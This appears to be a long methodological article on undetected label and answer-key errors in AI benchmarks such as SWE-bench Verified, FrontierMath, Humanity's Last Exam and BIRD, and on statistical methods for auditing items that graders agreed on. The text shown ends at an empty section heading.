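Teams that build AI benchmarks often ask experts to approve each question before release. An approved question, like a grade that both graders agree on, then stays in use unless someone has a reason to recheck it. Reviewers have re-examined four well-known benchmarks, and most of their estimates of the share of faulty items are between 15% and just over 40%.

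These percentages do not measure how often two graders make the same undetected error. The experts checked questions, answer keys and automatic tests, whereas graders in a typical evaluation judge an AI system's outputs, and on some benchmarks the experts had only a few minutes per item. A fault counts as a concordant error only if at least two people checked the item separately and both wrongly approved it, and the four benchmarks differ in how closely they meet that condition.

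### Faults that three reviewers all let through

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks based on real bug reports. An AI system reads the report and the surrounding code and writes a fix, which counts as correct only if it passes a set of hidden tests. In the larger collection that the tasks came from, some tests rejected good fixes, and some bug reports left out details that the tests required.

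OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company tried to remove tasks with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. It had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, with three of them separately rating each one from 0 to 3 on both problems. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either problem. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI drew the final 500 from the rest.

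This rule is stricter than adjudicating only disagreements, because no adjudicator could overrule a lone objector. Any serious fault still in the benchmark is one that all three developers missed or rated as minor. This benchmark therefore gives the clearest examples of concordant errors of the four, although the developers were grading tasks.

The first outside estimate of the share of faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified was reassuringly low. For *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) looked at 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, checked 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty.

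OpenAI re-examined SWE-bench Verified after the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

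In 49 of the 82, the tests required specific code details that a good fix could lack. For one task, the tests call a function named `get_annotation`, which is not named in the description. A programmer who solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests start. In another 26, the tests checked for things that were not required by the description. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests come from a change that fixed three. The other 7 had various faults.

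The 59.4% can't be extended to all 500 tasks. OpenAI chose these tasks because a model had trouble solving them, and faulty tests make a task hard to solve, so faults should be much more common among them than among the other 362. If the engineers judged the 82 faulty tasks correctly, at least 16.4% of the benchmark (82 / 500) is faulty, which is well above Brand and Denain's upper figure. A system that failed all 82 would score at most 83.6%, not far above the best system's 80.9%.

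The true share could be higher than 16.4%. Some tests may accept bad fixes, and those faults would mostly be in tasks that models appear to solve, which the audit left out. Models can also pass an unfair test if they have already seen the expected answer. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned an option that the tests required but the task description omitted. It seemed to have learned about the option from the software's release notes.

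These figures also give a rough estimate of how often all three original developers missed the same fault. The screening removed about 1,160 of the 1,699 tasks and kept about 539. If 16.4% of the kept tasks were faulty, all three developers missed about 88 faulty tasks. Even if every removed task was faulty, they missed 88 of about 1,250 faulty tasks, or 7%.

If the three developers made their mistakes independently, each would have to miss about 41% of the faulty tasks for all three to miss the same 7%, since 0.41³ is about 0.07. The figure would be higher if some of the removed tasks were sound, as OpenAI thinks likely. So either individual developers missed serious faults very often, or they tended to miss the same ones, and both are plausible. The developers had passed an entry test and had time to study each codebase, but many were new to the software they were reviewing.

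OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer signs that models had memorised the solutions. That was a reason to trust high scores on SWE-bench Pro more, but it was not evidence that its tests were fairer.

### When a second review misses most of the errors

Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness and ambiguity before it entered the benchmark. Epoch AI also had a random subsample reviewed a second time, and about 1 in 20 of those problems needed correction. Later, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put the known uncorrected errors at 2% of problems but assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

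Both figures were far too low. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a full human review would follow. A month later, Epoch AI released a corrected version with the following changes, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share changed or removed |
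|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The final figure is about eight times the 1 in 20 from the second reviews. If errors were as common in the subsample as in the finished benchmark, the second reviewers noticed only about one in eight of them. The comparison is rough because the benchmark grew between the two reviews, and the later review may have counted faults that the earlier reviewers would have accepted. Even so, different definitions of an error are hard to accept as the only explanation for such a large gap. Even a representative random sample will understate the error rate if the second reviewer overlooks the same errors as the first.

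At least two mathematicians, the author and an original peer reviewer, had accepted each faulty problem. But an author is not an independent grader, and a reviewer who starts from the author's solution can repeat the author's mistake. Someone who solves the problem from scratch is more likely to reach a different answer. The second reviews in the subsample are closer to the usual design with two graders, and the comparison suggests that most errors went unnoticed in them.

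Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that scores rose for all models while their ranking stayed similar. Correcting a faulty answer key usually has this effect. If a perfect system had lost the point on every faulty problem in Tiers 1–3, it would have scored only about 57% on the original version. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on those tiers. On the same assumption, the model was already solving nearly nine in ten of the problems without errors.

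The first leader on the corrected version was a newer model, Claude Fable 5, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, so its lead over the old record reflects both better mathematics and better answer keys. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy article that relies partly on unofficial leaderboards, compares the same model on both versions. GPT-5.5 rose from about 35% on the original Tier 4 (about 17 of 48 private problems) to 72.5% on the corrected one (about 30 of 41). The 12 corrected problems could account for nearly all of the increase, but only if the model got none of them right before the correction and almost all of them right afterward. Chance or different test settings may also have contributed.

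Undetected errors had also made the benchmark seem harder than it was. Epoch AI had assumed that 10% of problems were faulty and concluded that another 20% were probably too hard for the models of the time. With faults in 42% of problems, bad questions and answers could account for that entire 30%.

### Approvals that did not cover the answer

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 specialists. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe two rounds of expert review in *Humanity's Last Exam*. In the first, one to three reviewers with graduate degrees commented on each question. In the second, the organisers and a group of trusted reviewers chose which questions to include.

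Reviewers did not have to confirm that an answer was correct if doing so would take more than five minutes, as it often would for a graduate-level question. Many wrong answers may have entered the exam because nobody worked through them. If two reviewers approved such a question, they did not share an error in grading its answer, since neither of them graded it.

The way the organisers selected questions probably increased the share with wrong answer keys. They accepted only questions that leading AI models failed to answer, and a wrong key helps a question pass that filter because a model's correct answer is marked wrong. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, from which about 13,000 questions went on to human review. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong key and the models never happened to match it, all 2,100 of those would pass the filter and make up 16% of the questions that reached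 the reviewers.

In July 2025, researchers at FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, reported that published research contradicted 29% of the exam's answers to text-only questions in chemistry and biology. They had noticed errors while testing an agent on those questions. Phan and colleagues then reviewed a similar set themselves and found a rate of about 18%.

| Source of the estimate | Questions | What counted against a question | Share |
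|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues, audit before release | Sample of 300 from all subjects | Experts still disagreed with the answer after hearing from its author | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues, later review | Biology, chemistry and health | Several reviewers, with a reply from the author | About 18% |
| The same review under a stricter rule | Biology, chemistry and health | One reviewer's objection | 25% |
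| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Conflict with published research | 29% |

Most of the difference comes from the rule for combining reviewers' opinions. When Phan and colleagues counted every question that any reviewer objected to, their figure rose from 18% to 25%, 4 points below FutureHouse's. The two groups covered slightly different subjects and judged the answers by different evidence, which could easily explain the remaining gap.

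Phan and colleagues defend the lower figure by arguing that a single reviewer can be wrong. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed an answer the others had doubted. Some questions draw on a contributor's own laboratory experience, which a literature search can't confirm, and some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. These are good reasons not to treat every objection as an error. But the contributors who replied to the objections had a stake in their questions, since acceptance could bring them a share of a $500,000 prize fund and co-authorship of the paper. The true error rate in these subjects may well lie between 18% and 29%, but some of the disputed questions may have no answer that all specialists would accept.

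Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the entire exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several AI models attempted each question eight times, and reviewers at the technology company Alibaba weighed the results. They approved 668 questions unchanged. For the repairable ones, two teams of experts separately proposed corrections and an Alibaba expert settled the final wording, which made another 1,143 questions usable. The remaining 689 are marked as uncertain.

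Only 27% of the questions passed the review unchanged. The other 73% did not necessarily have wrong answers, because Zhai and colleagues also corrected ambiguous wording and faulty notation, and classed a question as uncertain when the available experts could not settle it.

The effect on scores better indicates how many faults mattered. Eight AI models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions that originally had a faulty statement or answer. If those questions accounted for the whole increase, they made up between 18% and 33% of the questions compared. That range is close to the estimates for chemistry and biology, although it covers more subjects.

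### Errors that survived a correction campaign

BIRD is a benchmark for AI systems that translate ordinary questions into SQL, the language used to search databases. It runs the system's query and a reference query on the same database and compares the results. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) randomly drew 200 of the 1,534 tasks in BIRD's development set and found 68 (34%) faulty.

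Because the sample was random, this figure extends to the whole set, with a margin of about 6.6 points either side. Most of the faults were in the reference queries. One task is to list the accounts of all clients who meet a condition, but the reference query stops after the first, so a system that lists them all is marked wrong. In other tasks, the question was ambiguous. For example, "the district with the highest average reading score" could mean the district with the highest average across its schools or the one containing the school with the best average.

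BIRD's maintainers had already tried to fix errors in the benchmark. In November 2025 they released a new version after five PhD students and engineers from industry reviewed the set, drawing on a year of user reports. That version left 47 of the 68 faulty tasks unchanged.

The original annotators and the later reviewers both left all 47 tasks in place, but these aren't necessarily all concordant errors. Some may have stayed unchanged because nobody looked at them closely, since a campaign that relies on users' reports is likely to concentrate on the tasks that users complained about. The maintainers could have examined and wrongly approved anywhere from 0 to 47 of them.

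Zhou and colleagues' own labels could also contain errors that both graders shared, because the team adjudicated only disagreements. Two PhD students independently judged the 200 random tasks and 98 others. They agreed on 86% of the total, with a kappa of about 0.73, and two professors decided the rest. The team also compared every label with outside lists of BIRD errors and rechecked any that differed. This check could reopen a task on which the students had agreed only if an outside source had already judged it differently.

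Other audits of BIRD have estimated error rates from 7% to 53%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the spread to differences in method and in what each audit counts as an error. An auditor who accepts any defensible reading of an ambiguous question will find far fewer errors than one who expects a single meaning.

Errors on this scale matter most when systems are close together, and only 1 to 3 points separate the leading systems on BIRD. Zhou and colleagues estimate that 37% of the updated set is still faulty. They calculate that, at that rate, a lead of less than about 5 points is not reliable evidence that one system is better, and that the top system can't be told apart from the next 20. This worst-case calculation assumes that each correction could help one system and hurt the other. Similar systems would often gain or lose together, as they seem to have done on FrontierMath, so a smaller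 lead may be enough. But Zhou and colleagues also cite an earlier audit of this kind of benchmark, in which correcting the errors moved some systems by as many as nine places in the rankings.

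## How should agreed items be sampled and audited?

A team can estimate the error rate among agreed items by drawing a random sample of them and having a more reliable expert regrade it. The FDA similarly recommends that researchers comparing two diagnostic tests apply a reference standard to some of the people on whom the tests agree. The calculation is simple, and the main difficulties are keeping hints from the auditor and allowing for errors that the auditor also misses.

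### Setting a limit and listing the items

The team should first write down which claim the audit has to support and the most label error that would still leave that claim sound. A limit of 1% of each system's outputs is safe when one AI system leads another by 5 points, but a 1-point lead needs a limit below 0.5%, which few teams have the resources to verify. For training data that only has to be mostly right, 5% may be acceptable. The team should set the limit before the audit, because afterwards it can find reasons to accept almost any result.

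The next step is to list every agreed item with its shared verdict, its subject, the AI system that produced the output and the graders' confidence, if recorded. Items on which the graders first differed but agreed after discussion should be grouped separately, since no adjudicator saw them either.

The team can then divide the list into groups and sample each one. The most important division is by shared verdict, because shared false acceptances and shared false rejections move the score in opposite directions, so a single combined rate is not enough to correct the score. The two rates can also differ enormously, as they did for the teacher and student labels that Jain and colleagues checked.

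Grouping agreed items by subject, system and confidence as well as verdict is worth doing only while the groups stay large enough to sample. Two verdicts, four subjects and three systems make 24 groups even before confidence is added, and an audit of 150 items would include about six from each.

### Drawing the sample

A random number generator should pick the items from each group. Ding and Wu sorted the tasks in each group by ID and published the seed for their random draw, so other researchers can repeat the draw and confirm that nobody picked convenient tasks.

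A sample of suspicious items can't replace a random one. S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, tested an AI judge that looked for corruption in transcripts of simulated governments. They drew 200 transcript segments at random because a sample of flagged segments would not show what the judge had missed. The judge had missed about a quarter of the segments that a majority of human annotators considered corrupt.

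A team can still recheck extra items that look doubtful, as long as it leaves them out of the error estimate. For *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), two researchers audited a random sample of 293 records that an AI agent had labelled, plus 25 others chosen because the agent's labels had low confidence. They calculated the error rate from the 293 alone. Including the other 25 would have given doubtful records more weight than they have in the full collection.

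### Regrading without hints

The auditor should receive the sampled agreed items mixed with disputed ones, in random order and without the original grades. Auditors may read an item less critically if they know two experts agreed on it, and may look for faults if they know a batch contains only disputed items.

It is hard to say how large either effect is. In Cecil and Freedman's study of medical chatbot answers, pairs of adjudicators mostly agreed that a section had an error, unlike the first annotators, but the sections they saw were already suspected of containing errors. In the SynthAVE audit by Scarinci and colleagues, the annotator who worked blind overturned fewer labels than the expert who could see the panel's label. Mixing takes little extra work, though, and the team needs some regraded disputes anyway to estimate the adjudicator's error rate.

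Auditors should also write their own grade before they see anyone else's. In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*, two researchers audited an AI agent's labels by starting from those labels and editing them, so the paper treats the agent's measured precision as an upper bound.

An auditor who works exactly as the original graders did will repeat many of their mistakes, so the auditor needs more time or better tools. For a proof, the auditor could solve the problem from scratch, open every cited paper or enter a doubtful lemma into a proof checker. Ding and Wu required reviewers to cite the lines of code or the software changes behind each judgment, which makes it harder to approve an item after a quick look.

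Even a good auditor will be undecided on some items, so the team needs a rule for counting them. The first SynthAVE expert was unsure about six labels, and counting those as wrong would have raised the overturn rate from 3.0% to 4.5%. The undecided share could be much larger for research-level proofs. If it is, the team should report the overturn rate both with and without undecided items counted as wrong.

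### From overturned grades to an error rate

The error rate of the final labels is the average of the hidden error rate on agreed items and the adjudicator's error rate on disputed items, weighted by each group's share of all items. Regrading a sample from each group gives an estimate of its error rate.

In a hypothetical evaluation, two experts grade 1,000 outputs as correct or incorrect. They agree on 880, and an adjudicator decides the other 120. The team draws 150 of the agreed items at random, and an auditor overturns 6. The estimated hidden error rate is 6 / 150 = 4.0%, or about 35 of the 880.

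An estimate based on six overturns is rough, with an exact 95% interval of about 1.5% to 8.5%. A sample of 150 would contain six or more errors only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 1.5%, and six or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were 8.5%. The agreed items could therefore include from 13 to 75 hidden errors.

The auditor also regrades 40 of the 120 disputed items and overturns 4 of the adjudicator's decisions, or 10%. Then

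residual label error = (0.88 × 4.0%) + (0.12 × 10%) = 3.5% + 1.2% = 4.7%

Scarinci and colleagues set the second term to zero by assuming their expert decided every dispute correctly. They acknowledge that they could not test this assumption with a single expert.

The second term can be the larger one. *TamilEOT* (2026) describes a dataset for detecting when someone speaking Tamil on the telephone has finished a turn. The final labels were 99.3% accurate on the 62.3% of test clips where two sources of labels agreed, 93.5% accurate on the disputed clips, and 97.1% accurate overall. About 85% of the remaining errors were therefore in the disputed clips, whereas in the invented evaluation about three-quarters are in the agreed items. The *TamilEOT* figures come from only 197 clips that one person listened to.

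Among the outputs the graders agreed on, they accepted 640 and rejected 240. The team sampled the two groups in proportion to their size.

| Group | Outputs | Audited | Overturned | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accepted | 640 | 109 | 5 | 29 |
| Both rejected | 240 | 41 | 1 | 6 |
| Disputed, then adjudicated | 120 | 40 | 4 | 12 |
| All | 1,000 | 190 | 10 | 47 |

Each audited item that both graders accepted represents 640 / 109, or about 5.9, outputs, while each audited dispute represents 3. Dividing all 10 overturns by all 190 audited items ignores these weights and gives an overturn rate of 5.3% instead of 4.7%.

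Weights matter more when a team samples some groups much more heavily than others. Without weights, Ding and Wu's estimate would have been 2.2% instead of 0.85%. A team should publish the counts for each group, the weights, and the interval so that readers can repeat the calculation.

The same reasoning can show in advance how many items to audit. Veskoukis and Kalles (2025), in *Governance by Evidence*, give the standard formula for the 95% margin of error when an auditor checks *n* items from a list of *N*:

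margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n ) × √( (N − n) / (N − 1) )

Here *p* is the expected error rate, and the last factor narrows the margin when the sample is a large part of the list. Veskoukis and Kalles checked 1,000 of 19,405 research papers that an AI system had screened. They assumed the worst case, a *p* of 50%, which gave a margin of 3.0 percentage points.

Hidden error rates are usually far below 50%, so a realistic guess for *p* is more useful than 50%. If *p* is 4% and there are 880 agreed items, auditing 150 gives a margin of about 2.9 points, 260 gives 2 points and 551 gives 1 point. The formula is approximate and works poorly when the audit overturns few items, so the team should use it for planning and calculate an exact interval afterwards.

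### What a clean audit proves

Suppose the auditor overturns nothing. If the true hidden error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen items contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large *n*, the solution is close to *p* = 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons, who may otherwise take zero complications in a small group of patients as proof of safety. The paper applies the rule when *n* is above 30.

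If an audit of 60 agreed items finds no errors, the hidden error rate could still be as high as about 5%, or 44 wrong grades among 880 agreed items. If an audit of 300 finds none, the upper limit is about 1%. One overturned grade raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of items audited, and two raise it to 6.3/*n*. With 300 items, those limits are 1.6% and 2.1%.

A team that audits 300 items to show an error rate below 1% will succeed only if it finds no errors. If the true rate is 0.5%, the chance of finding none is only 22%, so most such teams would fail even though their labels were good enough. The plan is reasonable only if the team expects a rate far below 1%. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance of finding no errors is 74%.

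### Where to spend expert hours

For a fixed number of audits, the overall estimate is most precise when the number drawn from each group is proportional to

group size × √( p(1 − p) )

where *p* is the group's expected error rate. Larger groups get more audits because they contribute more to the total. Groups with higher error rates get more because their results are harder to predict, at least while the rates are below 50%.

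If the team in the invented evaluation expected 6% of the accepted outputs and 1% of the rejected ones to have wrong grades, the rule would assign about 130 of the 150 audits to the accepted outputs and 20 to the rejected ones, instead of 109 and 41. But if the 1% guess is far too low, 20 audits may not reveal it, because finding no errors in 20 items is compatible with an error rate of up to 14%. Every group should therefore have a minimum number of audits.

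The largest group also needs a reasonable share of the audit sample. If Ding and Wu had sampled each group in proportion to its size, they would have checked about 73 of the tasks that the AI model had judged sound, instead of 40. If they had found no errors in those 73, the upper limit on that group's error rate would have been about 4% instead of 7.5%.

Reviewing agreed items also takes time away from reviewing disputes, where each hour fixes many more labels. In the invented evaluation, this is true even after adjudication, because a second reading corrects one in 10 disputed labels, compared with one in 25 agreed labels.

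But reading every dispute twice would correct at most 12 labels and provide no information about the other 35 errors. A team should probably spend its hours on disputes if it only wants better training data, but if it publishes a score, it also needs to know how many errors remain, which requires auditing both agreed and disputed items.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) describes a design that serves both purposes. The adjudicator sees each disputed item with a high probability and each agreed item with a lower one, and the researchers set both probabilities in advance. They then divide each correction by the probability that the adjudicator would see the item. In the invented evaluation, each agreed item has a 17% chance (150 / 880) of being audited, so each overturn counts as about 5.9 errors and the six together count as about 35. Under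 disagreement-triggered adjudication, that probability is zero for agreed items. The correction would require dividing by zero, so reweighting the adjudicated disputes cannot make up for the missing audits.

Chew and Williams also use the graders' labels to predict what the adjudicator would decide, then correct the prediction with the cases that the adjudicator did see:

corrected label = prediction + (adjudicator's label − prediction) / probability of adjudication

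For items the adjudicator did not see, the corrected label is the prediction. In tests on simulated data and on Wikipedia comments, the method reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using adjudicated labels alone, when the graders' labels were informative. It works even if the graders' errors are correlated, but it assumes the adjudicator is always right.

### When the auditor is wrong

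Auditors make mistakes too. Let *s* be the share of wrong agreed grades that the auditor overturns and *f* the auditor's false-alarm rate, meaning the share of correct agreed grades that the auditor overturns by mistake. If *h* is the true hidden error rate, then

overturn rate = h × s + (1 − h) × f

Solving for *h* gives

h = (overturn rate − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) introduced it, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges.

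An auditor who misses half the errors and raises no false alarms has an *s* of 50% and an *f* of zero. The overturn rate is then half the true error rate, so the 4.0% overturn rate in the invented evaluation would mean a hidden error rate of 8.0%. The table shows how much the estimated error rate depends on the auditor at that overturn rate.

| Errors the auditor catches, s | False-alarm rate, f | Hidden error rate | Hidden errors among 880 |
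|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4.0% | 35 |
| 50% | 0% | 8.0% | 70 |
| 50% | 1% | 6.1% | 54 |
| 90% | 2% | 2.3% | 20 |
| 90% | 4% | 0% | 0 |

Because nearly all the audited items have correct grades, even a 2% false-alarm rate would produce about 3 false overturns in 150 audits, half of the 6 that the auditor reported.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to an AI classifier that decides whether two reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. In a calibration test, the classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. When the classifier matches fewer than 3.2% of pairs, the corrected estimate is negative, and the paper sets it to zero.

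That classifier was accurate enough for its own task, but an auditor with the same false-alarm rate could not measure a hidden error rate of a few per cent. Three false alarms in 94 are compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate of about 0.7% to 9%, and a rate at the upper end could by itself produce every overturn in most audits. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* includes this uncertainty in its intervals by repeatedly resampling both the papers and the calibration test results.

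Rechecking every overturn can bring false alarms close to zero. When a reviewer disagreed with an existing label, Ding and Wu checked the source code and its later changes, and sometimes ran the program, before changing the label. But this doesn't find errors that the auditor missed. Rechecking only the overturns can therefore lower the estimated error rate but never raise it, much as retesting only the disputed results of two diagnostic tests can only raise their agreement.

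Measuring how many errors the auditor misses is harder. One way is to slip outputs with known flaws into the batch. If the auditor catches 15 of 20, *s* is about 75%, and the 4.0% overturn rate is corrected to 5.3%. With only 20 planted flaws, *s* could be from 51% to 91%, so the corrected rate could be from 4.4% to 7.9%, before allowing for chance in the audit itself.

The planted flaws must also be as hard to find as the ones that two experts have already missed. An auditor who catches 90% of ordinary flaws may catch far fewer of these harder ones. In the earlier example where a tenth of the items were hard for everyone, a third expert would be wrong on about half of the items that the first two both got wrong, so *s* would be about 50%. The second reviewers of FrontierMath may have noticed only about one error in eight, which would be an *s* of about 12%.

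A low *s* also makes the correction unstable, because the formula divides by *s* − *f*. If an auditor catches 25% of errors and raises no false alarms, the correction multiplies every chance fluctuation in the overturn rate by 4. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that, when a judge is weak, the correction amplifies mistakes in the assumed values of *s* and *f* in the same way. Choosing a better auditor or allowing more time per item therefore usually helps more than using a larger sample with an elaborate correction.

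### Correcting a system's score

Once the team knows the direction of each overturn, it can correct the score of the system it evaluated:

corrected score = reported score − (false acceptances − false rejections) / number of outputs

In the invented evaluation, both graders accepted 640 outputs and the adjudicator accepted 60 of the disputed ones, so the reported score is 70%. The audit suggests 29 false acceptances and 6 false rejections among the agreed items. Of the adjudicator's 4 overturned decisions, 3 were false acceptances and 1 was a false rejection, which stand for 9 and 3 outputs. The corrected score is

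70% − (38 − 9) / 1,000 = 67.1%

The audit gives this figure a 95% margin of error of about ±2.7 points for these 1,000 outputs. For new outputs of the same kind, the margin is about ±4 points, because the 1,000 outputs are themselves a sample. If the auditor missed half the errors of each kind, the correction would double and the score would be about 64%.

A correction can also raise a score. Jain and colleagues audited clips where their classroom program agreed with the transcripts as well as clips where it disagreed. Correcting the labels raised the program's score for recognising teachers from 0.84 to 0.94 on F1, which accounts for both missed and false detections. Roughly two-thirds of the program's apparent errors were errors in the labels.

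Auditing only the items labeled positive can reveal false positives but not missed cases. Veskoukis and Kalles used an AI system to count how often published studies rely on legally regulated kinds of data. After an audit, they multiplied the count of 2,329 by 0.415, which leaves about 967. They note that this removes false positives but does not add the cases the system missed. They also used the same multiplier for every industry and year, and for every law without its own audit result, which is accurate only if the error rates are similar throughout.

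The team may also want to correct the score of a later system without a new audit. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to do this for AI judges, and the same formula works for adjudicated labels:

true accuracy = (reported accuracy − a) / (b − a)

Here *a* is the share of flawed outputs labeled correct, and *b* is the share of correct outputs labeled correct. In the invented evaluation, *a* is 38 out of 329, or 11.6%, and *b* is 662 out of 671, or 98.7%. If a later system scores 80% with the same graders and adjudicator, its estimated true accuracy is (80 − 11.6) / (98.7 − 11.6), or 78.5%.

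The formula also gives the accuracy at which the bias changes direction. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, so reported scores are too high when the true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above. For the labels in the invented evaluation, the bias changes direction at about 90%.

The formula still holds if the later system produces a different share of flawed outputs, but not if its flaws are harder to notice. Harder-to-notice flaws make *a* larger than the estimate from the old audit, so the corrected score is still too high. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that using one calibration for several models can bias comparisons between them for this reason. A claim that a new system is now better than an old one therefore needs a fresh audit of the new system's outputs.

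### When to widen the audit

The audit is too small to support the team's claim if the upper end of the interval is above the limit the team set at the start. With a limit of 5%, the invented audit is too small, because the hidden error rate could be as high as 8.5%. Auditing another 150 items and finding 6 more errors would narrow the interval to about 2% to 7%, but the upper end would still be above the limit. The team would then have to regrade most of the agreed items or make a weaker claim.

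A single overturn can also justify a wider check if other items might share its cause. If the auditor finds that the marking scheme omits a necessary condition, the team should check every item to which the condition applies. Ding and Wu's two overturned labels both came from one subtype, which covered model claims that a flaw survived in duplicate code. Only about 45 tasks had that label, so it would have been practical to recheck them all. The team should correct any errors it finds this way but, as with other targeted checks, should not count them as part of the random sample.

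An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that the team fixed the audit's sample size in advance. If the team instead recalculates the interval after every few items and stops when it likes the result, the interval will miss the true value more than 5% of the time. A confidence sequence avoids this problem by giving a series of intervals, one after each audited item, constructed so that in at least 95% of audits every interval contains the true value. The team can therefore extend the audit or stop at any point without losing the 95% guarantee.

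*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, October 2026) introduced ATLAS, a method that combines confidence sequences with choosing what to audit next based on the results so far. ATLAS starts with predictions of how often each group's labels are wrong and updates them after every audit. It assigns most audits to groups that are large and have uncertain labels, following the allocation rule above, but always spreads some across all groups in proportion to size. It adjusts each result for the chance of selecting that item, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the predictions are poor.

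ATLAS builds its intervals from imaginary bets. For each possible error rate, it starts with two stakes of 1. Before each audit, it bets one stake that the next estimate will be above that rate and the other that it will be below. If that rate is the true one, the bets are fair, and the chance that a given stake ever grows to 40 is at most 1 in 40. ATLAS rules out a rate when either of its stakes reaches 40, and the remaining rates form the interval. Because each rate has two stakes, the chance that ATLAS ever rules out the true rate is at most 2 in 40, or 5%.

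Lin and colleagues tested ATLAS on four datasets that already had corrected labels. The main one had 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya. The table gives the number of audits needed to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence. The first three columns of numbers are medians from 100 simulated audits.

| Dataset | ATLAS | ATLAS, choosing items purely at random | An earlier confidence sequence | Fixed sample size |
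|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan wildlife records | 603 | 814 | 4,021 | 1,481 |
| CIFAR-10N (images) | 790 | 980 | 4,035 | 1,434 |
| ReImageNet (images) | 1,394 | 1,539 | 2,216 | 748 |
| CleanCoNLL (names in text) | 281 | 293 | 435 | 119 |

The last column uses a standard approximation and assumes the auditor already knows how variable the errors are, so a real audit with a fixed sample size would need some extra items to be safe.

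ATLAS reduced the sample size most on the Kenyan records, where errors were strongly clustered by camera station. On CleanCoNLL, it needed almost as large a sample as random selection, and a fixed sample would have been smaller than either. Judging by the fixed sample size, only about 1% of CleanCoNLL's labels are wrong, so it is the closest of the four datasets to a typical set of agreed grades. A team with 880 agreed items may therefore do better to fix the sample size in advance. ATLAS is more attractive when there are tens of thousands of items, or when the team wants to be able to stop early if the first results are clearly bad.

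Lin and colleagues also tried a Bayesian method that needs fewer audits but relies on a model of how errors are distributed. They used it to estimate species diversity in the Kenyan records. The diversity score fell from 8.16 with the labels as submitted to 4.94 after expert correction, partly because mislabelling a common animal as a rare one can raise the score considerably. The Bayesian method needed a median of only 250 audits. Its interval contained the true score when the audit stopped in 96 of 100 simulated audits, but it contained the true score at every check along the way in only 71. A team that chose for itself when to stop could therefore be wrong far more often than the nominal 4.5%.

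Neither method allows for the auditor's mistakes, because Lin and colleagues treat the experts' corrected labels as the truth. If the hidden error rate is 8% and the auditor misses half the errors, the confidence sequence will converge on 4%. Further audits by the same person will only narrow the interval around that wrong value.

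## Can shared errors be estimated or found without an expert audit?

A random audit requires an expert who is more reliable than the original graders, and in some fields no such expert is available. Teams can instead try to estimate shared errors from the grades alone, plant known errors, or use a checker that works differently from a human grader. Each method saves expert time but relies on an assumption that may be false. Methods that use only the grades, for example, usually assume that graders err independently.

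### Inferring error rates from the grades

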